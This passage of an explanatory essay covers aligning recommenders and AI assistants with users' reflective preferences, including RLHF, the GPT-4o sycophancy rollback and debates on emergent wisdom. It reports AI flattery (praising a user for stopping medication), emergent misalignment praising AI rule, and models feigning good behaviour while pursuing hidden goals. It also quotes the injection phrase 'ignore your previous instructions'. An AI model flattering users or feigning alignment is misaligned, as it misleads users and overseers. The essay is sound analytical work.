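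They proposed four directions for research. One is to develop better measures of alignment, which Vendrov had also found missing. Another is to let the people a recommender affects help design it. Their example is a volunteer food delivery service where drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own preferences. The models then voted on how to allocate deliveries by ranking the options, with higher places earning more points. The researchers involved reported a better distribution of food, and people thought the system was fairer.

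The other two directions are closer to the 2019 designs. In interactive value learning, a recommender keeps learning what its users value by communicating with them, whereas most feeds learn from passive scrolling. The last direction is to design around informed, deliberative judgments, as the monthly review does.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Asking people about single posts is much easier than asking them to review a month. Milli, Carroll and colleagues used answers about single tweets to audit Twitter's ranking in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants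 saw all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see more like each one.

The algorithm's tweets expressed much more anger than the recent, unranked ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). Participants still rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. They clearly preferred the recent ones only when the tweets were political, by 0.18. These results support a narrower complaint than Vendrov and Nixon's, that Twitter's ranking failed its users most clearly on politics.

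Milli and colleagues then tried ranking by stated preference. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept each person's top ten out of about twenty. The tweets in these feeds expressed more happiness, less anger and less partisanship than those the algorithm chose. But this was mostly because the feeds contained fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feeds.

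This was an exploratory exercise with few tweets to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of them. With millions available, people might have said yes to some polite tweets from political opponents. Using hostility to break ties between equally rated tweets also seems to be a partial fix. When Milli and colleagues tried this, hostile tweets became much less common and people didn't see more from their own side.

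Answers like these are only a proxy for considered preferences. Participants gave them just after reading each tweet, in a survey that covered about twenty. Two people might both say no to every tweet from an opponent, then notice that they hadn't seen one in a month. One might want a few back, while the other might be delighted. Their survey answers would be the same, so a company would have to show them what that month looked like before it could treat them differently.

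### Practice for more general AI

Vendrov and Nixon wanted this work done mainly because it might help align artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. They argued that aligning recommenders and aligning such AI share several problems. Both kinds of system have to understand what people value from what they say, learn from far fewer human judgments than they need, explain their choices, and ask when they are unsure. Both also have to resist manipulation, and work on recommenders offers plenty of practice at this because intelligence agencies and marketers constantly attack them.

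Recommenders also have billions of real users, some of whom would happily try an experimental interface. Researchers could quickly test whether an idea worked on people with complicated goals, rather than in the usual simple simulated world. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that solving the problem for recommenders would solve 1–10% of the problem for general AI. From this, Vendrov estimated a reduction in AI risk of 0.01–0.1%, but said he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

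Shah didn't expect much to carry over from recommenders to general AI. He thought the core difficulty of AI alignment is that the system acts deliberately and makes plans in situations nobody has seen before, which recommenders don't do. He also thought anyone who cared about aligning general AI would do better to work on it directly.

Vendrov replied that this was the real crux. He wasn't sure what Shah meant by "deliberately", but said that a small and growing share of recommenders used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward. He wrote that these systems could certainly carry out complex new sequences of actions towards an objective, and that they encountered new situations all the time. Shah asked how he knew. It seemed to Shah that most such systems repeated what had worked before, with possible exceptions among the very largest, such as the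 game-playing program AlphaZero. Vendrov offered no example of a recommender making a plan, and the exchange seems to have stopped there.

Shah's argument about planning is the stronger one. But much of what Vendrov and Nixon hoped to learn was about people, and that doesn't depend on whether the software plans. Facebook's trouble with comments and reshares shows how a proxy for people's values can go wrong, even if its ranking model never planned anything. But the case for focusing on recommenders has weakened because conversational assistants now have enormous numbers of real users too.

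Vendrov and Nixon also saw ways that success could do harm. One was dual use, since a company that can reduce anger can also increase it, and one that knows its users' long-term goals can make itself a bigger part of their lives. It could also quietly hide criticism of itself. They also worried about partial alignment, where a company removes the obvious faults but leaves worse ones that are harder to detect.

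The last risk Vendrov and Nixon described was false confidence. In 2019 they thought the public was healthily sceptical of AI. If people came to see their recommenders as empathetic and reliable, they might let AI make more important decisions, and the methods that had worked on recommenders might then fail on more capable systems. Vendrov and Nixon didn't estimate how likely this was, but they listed it first among the things they were most unsure about.

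## Assistants and language models judged by the same standard

In 2019 Vendrov and Nixon counted personal assistants as recommenders and called language the richest signal a person can give a machine. The assistants of the time mostly set timers and played songs, so few people told them much. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people began telling software about their marriages, symptoms and unfinished novels.

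A video feed can detect that the viewer with the 21-hour log keeps watching past midnight, but an assistant built on a language model can ask why. It can add up the hours in the log, point out which were late at night, and check whether the viewer meant the answer "only documentaries." Unlike a filter that only predicts anger, it can also follow a qualified request, such as one for a calm evening unless a hurricane is coming.

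But an assistant also writes the content it shows people. A feed can only rank what somebody has posted, which other people can usually see and complain about. An assistant can praise one person's business plan in a message that no one else will read, and the person it flatters is unlikely to report it.

### Training on approval

Companies turn a language model into an assistant partly by training it on people's reactions. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. The company then trains a second model, the reward model, to score replies in a way that predicts those choices. If reply A scores *a* and reply B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). This is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A scores one point higher. The company then adjusts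 the assistant so that its replies score higher.

Points count the same whether an assistant gains them by flattery or accuracy. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people would pick. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written reply that endorsed a user's mistake to a correct one.

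OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, and within days users were posting screenshots of absurd praise, including a reply that congratulated someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to tone down the praise, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

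OpenAI first said, on 29 April, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On 2 May it added that the update had combined several changes that each looked helpful alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

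OpenAI published no figures, but invented ones show how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the company ignores thumbs, the honest reply scores higher. If it adds the two signals with equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, by 1.5 to 1.3. The same happens whenever thumbs have more than half the weight of the main signal, even though nobody has decided that the assistant should flatter people.

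OpenAI had evidence against the update before releasing it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company's automated evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns and later called this the wrong decision.

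This partly fits Vendrov's account of the marginal user, in which a team drops whatever doesn't improve its A/B test results. But it isn't clear that this test measured users who were about to leave, and OpenAI reversed the change within days once people complained. The flattery was easy to catch because even strangers found it funny. A milder version that made people slightly too sure of themselves might have passed the same test and stayed in place.

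OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to block a release over bad behaviour even when the metrics looked good. In an August 2025 post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, it said it cared less about time spent than about whether people finished what they came to do. It also said it tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful. But return visits alone can't show whether a person comes back because the assistant is useful or because it agrees with them.

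Later that month OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and so many people objected that it brought the old model back for paying users within days. Some of them had used GPT-4o for months, so their opinion was more considered than a thumbs-up, and they had not necessarily all been fooled. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that it would be bad if users felt better after talking to ChatGPT while it nudged them away from their longer-term wellbeing, "however they define it". He thought OpenAI had a better chance of detecting this than earlier companies, because it could use ChatGPT to ask people how they were getting on with their goals.

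Asking people right after a conversation isn't enough to tell whether they would endorse it on reflection. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss conflicts from their own lives with either a flattering or a less flattering model. The flattered group became more certain they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies higher and trusted the model more. The researchers asked soon after the conversation, so the study doesn't show how many would have changed their minds after speaking to the other person.

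### Reliance that a person would endorse

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave, and the company also uses it in training them. It contains the standard almost word for word. Anthropic asks Claude to judge a person's reliance on it by whether the person would endorse that reliance "on reflection". The phrase is common in moral philosophy, so its use here is not evidence that Vendrov influenced the document.

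Anthropic considers it acceptable for people to rely on Claude for code they don't want to learn to write, but Claude should take it into account if they have said they want to improve. If someone comes to Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while encouraging them to have other support in their lives. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted person who cares about them, because it does them good and not because they feel compelled. Anthropic also warns Claude against paternalism, which partly answers Shah's worry about software that pushes everyone away from mindless fun.

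This standard is hard for a model to meet in the middle of a conversation. Claude has to estimate a user's extrapolated volition, usually from a few paragraphs of text. Suppose a junior programmer asks for one function a day for a year. Each request is sensible, and they would endorse it on its own, but looking back over the year they might be dismayed at how little they can write alone. Similarly, the viewer couldn't see the problem in single episodes, only in the weekly log.

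An assistant with a memory could help the programmer look back over their year. But it could also learn from that memory what a person likes to hear, and OpenAI reported that memory had in some cases made GPT-4o's flattery worse. Anthropic also has a commercial incentive to encourage reliance on Claude, whether or not programmers will be glad of it, because it charges many business customers by the amount of text its models process. The constitution is good evidence of what Anthropic is aiming for, but not of how often Claude achieves it.

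### An official who can bend a rule

So far the person talking to the model has also been the customer. When a government office or an airline uses a language model for its help desk, that organization is the customer, and the person seeking help has no say in the model's settings.

In *The Hero as Flexible Bureaucrat* (2025), Vendrov writes that almost anyone would bend a rule to save millions of lives. He asks whether you would bend one to save a stranger an hour of unnecessary paperwork, knowing that your boss might use it as a pretext to fire you. In his view this is a small kind of heroism, and a society becomes more humane when people repeat it millions of times. Replacing officials with language models makes sense if you see them as faulty robots, but if you see a flexible official's work as noble, these are "precisely the jobs we should protect". Nothing Human gives the subtitle as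 "against efficiency and accountability".

Vendrov is right that something would be lost, but officials don't bend rules for everyone. In a 2015 experiment, Ariel White, Noah Nathan and Julie Faller emailed American election officials simple questions about voting and found that the officials were less likely to answer people with Latino names. An official who can quietly save one person an hour can also delay someone else without anyone noticing. Accountability exists partly to prevent that, and Vendrov dismisses it rather quickly in his subtitle.

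A language model also might not have to be rigid, since an office could tell it to waive a form whenever the form serves no purpose. But the model would then be following a broader rule that the office had approved and could withdraw, whereas Vendrov's official takes a personal risk without permission. A model has no job to lose. If it did waive forms without permission, it might do so for everyone who told the same story, and people would hear about it within a day.

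In its constitution, Anthropic generally prefers judgment to fixed rules, but it asks Claude to follow a business's reasonable instructions even when the business gives no reason, much as a new employee would. A Claude model on a help desk would therefore usually insist on the form. Anthropic does want it to tell people what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere, though this may not help if the office no longer employs anyone they could ask.

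In another essay from 2025, *To All Language Models Reading This*, Vendrov addresses the models directly. He opens with "Please hold your previous instructions with an open mind" and says he feels nervous, as though he had just stood up to speak to a crowd. Nearly all writers could once count on having a few readers and then being safely forgotten.

Vendrov's opening line sounds like a polite version of "ignore your previous instructions", a phrase people hide in web pages to hijack assistants, though he asks only for an open mind. Companies have good reason to train models not to reconsider their instructions just because a stranger asks politely, since people with bad intentions can exploit that willingness. An official can bend a rule safely only if they have the judgment to tell a deserving case from a con. Whether a language model can safely do the same depends largely on whether it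 has any such judgment.

### Emergent wisdom

In 2026 Vendrov posted transcripts on LessWrong of three conversations about "emergent wisdom" in language models. The term roughly means good judgment that appears in a model as it becomes more capable, without anyone training it in directly. He spoke first with David Dalrymple, a researcher known as Davidad, and then with Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, and Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI.

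Dalrymple had already stated his position in *Dialogue* (January 2026), a written debate with Alfour on whether there is a "natural abstraction" of Good. A natural abstraction is a concept that any capable learner would arrive at because it summarises the world so efficiently. "Tree" is a likely example. Dalrymple thinks goodness may be another, and that models went from only mirroring human values to grasping goodness somewhere between GPT-4 (2023) and Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025).

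AlphaGo Zero made Vendrov more pessimistic about AI, according to *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about his views. The program became superhuman at Go without studying any human games, which showed that a machine could gain great ability without human values. He became more hopeful in 2025, when successive models began to answer his test questions about wisdom well. He now puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5%.

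In a passage that Vendrov quotes, Dalrymple argues that in practice the most efficient way for a system to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and correct them by finding more coherent explanations. The system learns moral concepts along with the rest, which makes it "much much easier" to get it to behave well. Dalrymple acknowledges that a system could in principle be strategically capable without being moral.

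The podcast links this to research on "emergent misalignment". In the best-known experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. On a set of unrelated questions, the model then gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, including praise for AI ruling over humans. This didn't happen when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model seems to have learned to behave badly in general, more than to write a particular kind of code. Training a model to behave well in one area may likewise improve its behavior in others.

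The experiment supports the idea of a bundle, but it doesn't show what the good bundle contains. A model trained on people's approval might have learned "be good" or "be what thoughtful people call good", and the two would look alike in nearly every conversation. Betley's result also shows that a little training can undo the good behaviour.

Alfour dissented sharply in the January debate, where the two tried to turn their disagreement into specific predictions instead of settling it. *The Compendium* (2024), which he wrote with Connor Leahy and others, gives the background to his doubts. It argues that nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people, and that the problem is far larger than the technical work companies are doing on it. On that view, a model's good answers today are weak evidence of how it would use far greater power.

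*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, describes how a model trained with methods like today's could learn that appearing to behave well earns reward, and so behave well while pursuing other goals. Talking to such a model for longer wouldn't necessarily reveal those goals.

After reading the January debate, Vendrov described a dilemma. He thinks Dalrymple understands the dangers of AI better than almost anyone, and that Dalrymple was persuaded mostly by talking to language models for thousands of hours. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who studies how models behave, was persuaded the same way. Both say that existing benchmarks don't measure goodness well and that people have to experience it in conversation.

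If they are wrong, language models, the Claude Opus models in particular, have fooled an expert into thinking the models could safely improve themselves without limit. Vendrov would then want a "strategic reserve" of safety researchers who don't talk to models, which Dalrymple also recommends. If they are right, technical alignment is basically solved, and the remaining work is to scale up the good models and hold back the bad ones. Vendrov doesn't expect conclusive evidence either way, so he keeps some probability on both and concludes that alignment researchers still have work to do. He later agreed that his summary didn't fairly represent Dalrymple's view, and added the quotation so readers could see the original wording.

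Dalrymple could also be right about present models but wrong about what they would become after redesigning themselves, or right about Claude but wrong about its competitors. Because the evidence is personal experience, it matters whose experience it is. In the discussion under *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, a LessWrong moderator wrote that it was hard to tell whether some of Janus's work was crazy or important. The moderator recalled rejecting a comment by an AI agent that Janus was running, then eventually approving it after Janus vouched for it.

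The GPT-4o case supports both sides. Users in the A/B test liked a model that was flattering them, so people's pleasure in talking to a model is poor evidence of its character. But some expert testers felt that something was off when they talked to the model, and the benchmarks missed it. Dalrymple's thousands of hours count as evidence, but they would be stronger evidence if he had written down in advance which answers would have changed his mind back.

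### Could a model predict a user's verdict?

Even if models are becoming wise, it doesn't follow that they could work out what each user would endorse on reflection, and so supply the judgments that companies find too expensive to collect. Dalrymple makes no such claim in the passage Vendrov quotes. Dalrymple uses "alignment" to mean making a system behave as a good agent, whereas Vendrov and Nixon had each user's own values in mind. If someone thought carefully for a month and still wanted revenge on a former business partner, a good agent would refuse to help, but an agent that followed the person's considered wishes would agree to.

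In ordinary cases, such as viewing habits or a programmer's dependence on Claude, the two kinds of agent would mostly agree. A wise model might predict people's considered judgments quite well in these cases, but average accuracy would be a poor test of that. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users would endorse how much they rely on an assistant. A model that predicts "yes" for everyone is right 90% of the time but misses all 100 people who would want something to change.

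Users are the obvious people to check the predictions, since the judgments are theirs. At least some of them would have to review their logs without the assistant, perhaps with a friend, because an assistant that helps them reflect may talk them into the verdict it predicted. Vendrov wants some researchers to stay away from models for much the same reason. Someone other than the company should also hold the results, because a company that charges by use benefits when users answer "yes".

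Some people may have no settled verdict to predict. Vendrov says he often resolves inner conflicts with a method inspired by *The Dice Man*, a novel about a man who lets dice make his decisions, and that this feels fair and "fully endorsed". He credits Ngo with the theory that picking one side at random to decide is an unusually good fallback when the sides can't negotiate or when negotiating would take too much effort. A viewer torn between comedy and sleep might endorse rolling a die each night without ever endorsing a particular number of hours of viewing. An assistant could offer to roll the die, but it would be wrong to tell the viewer which side they really agreed with.
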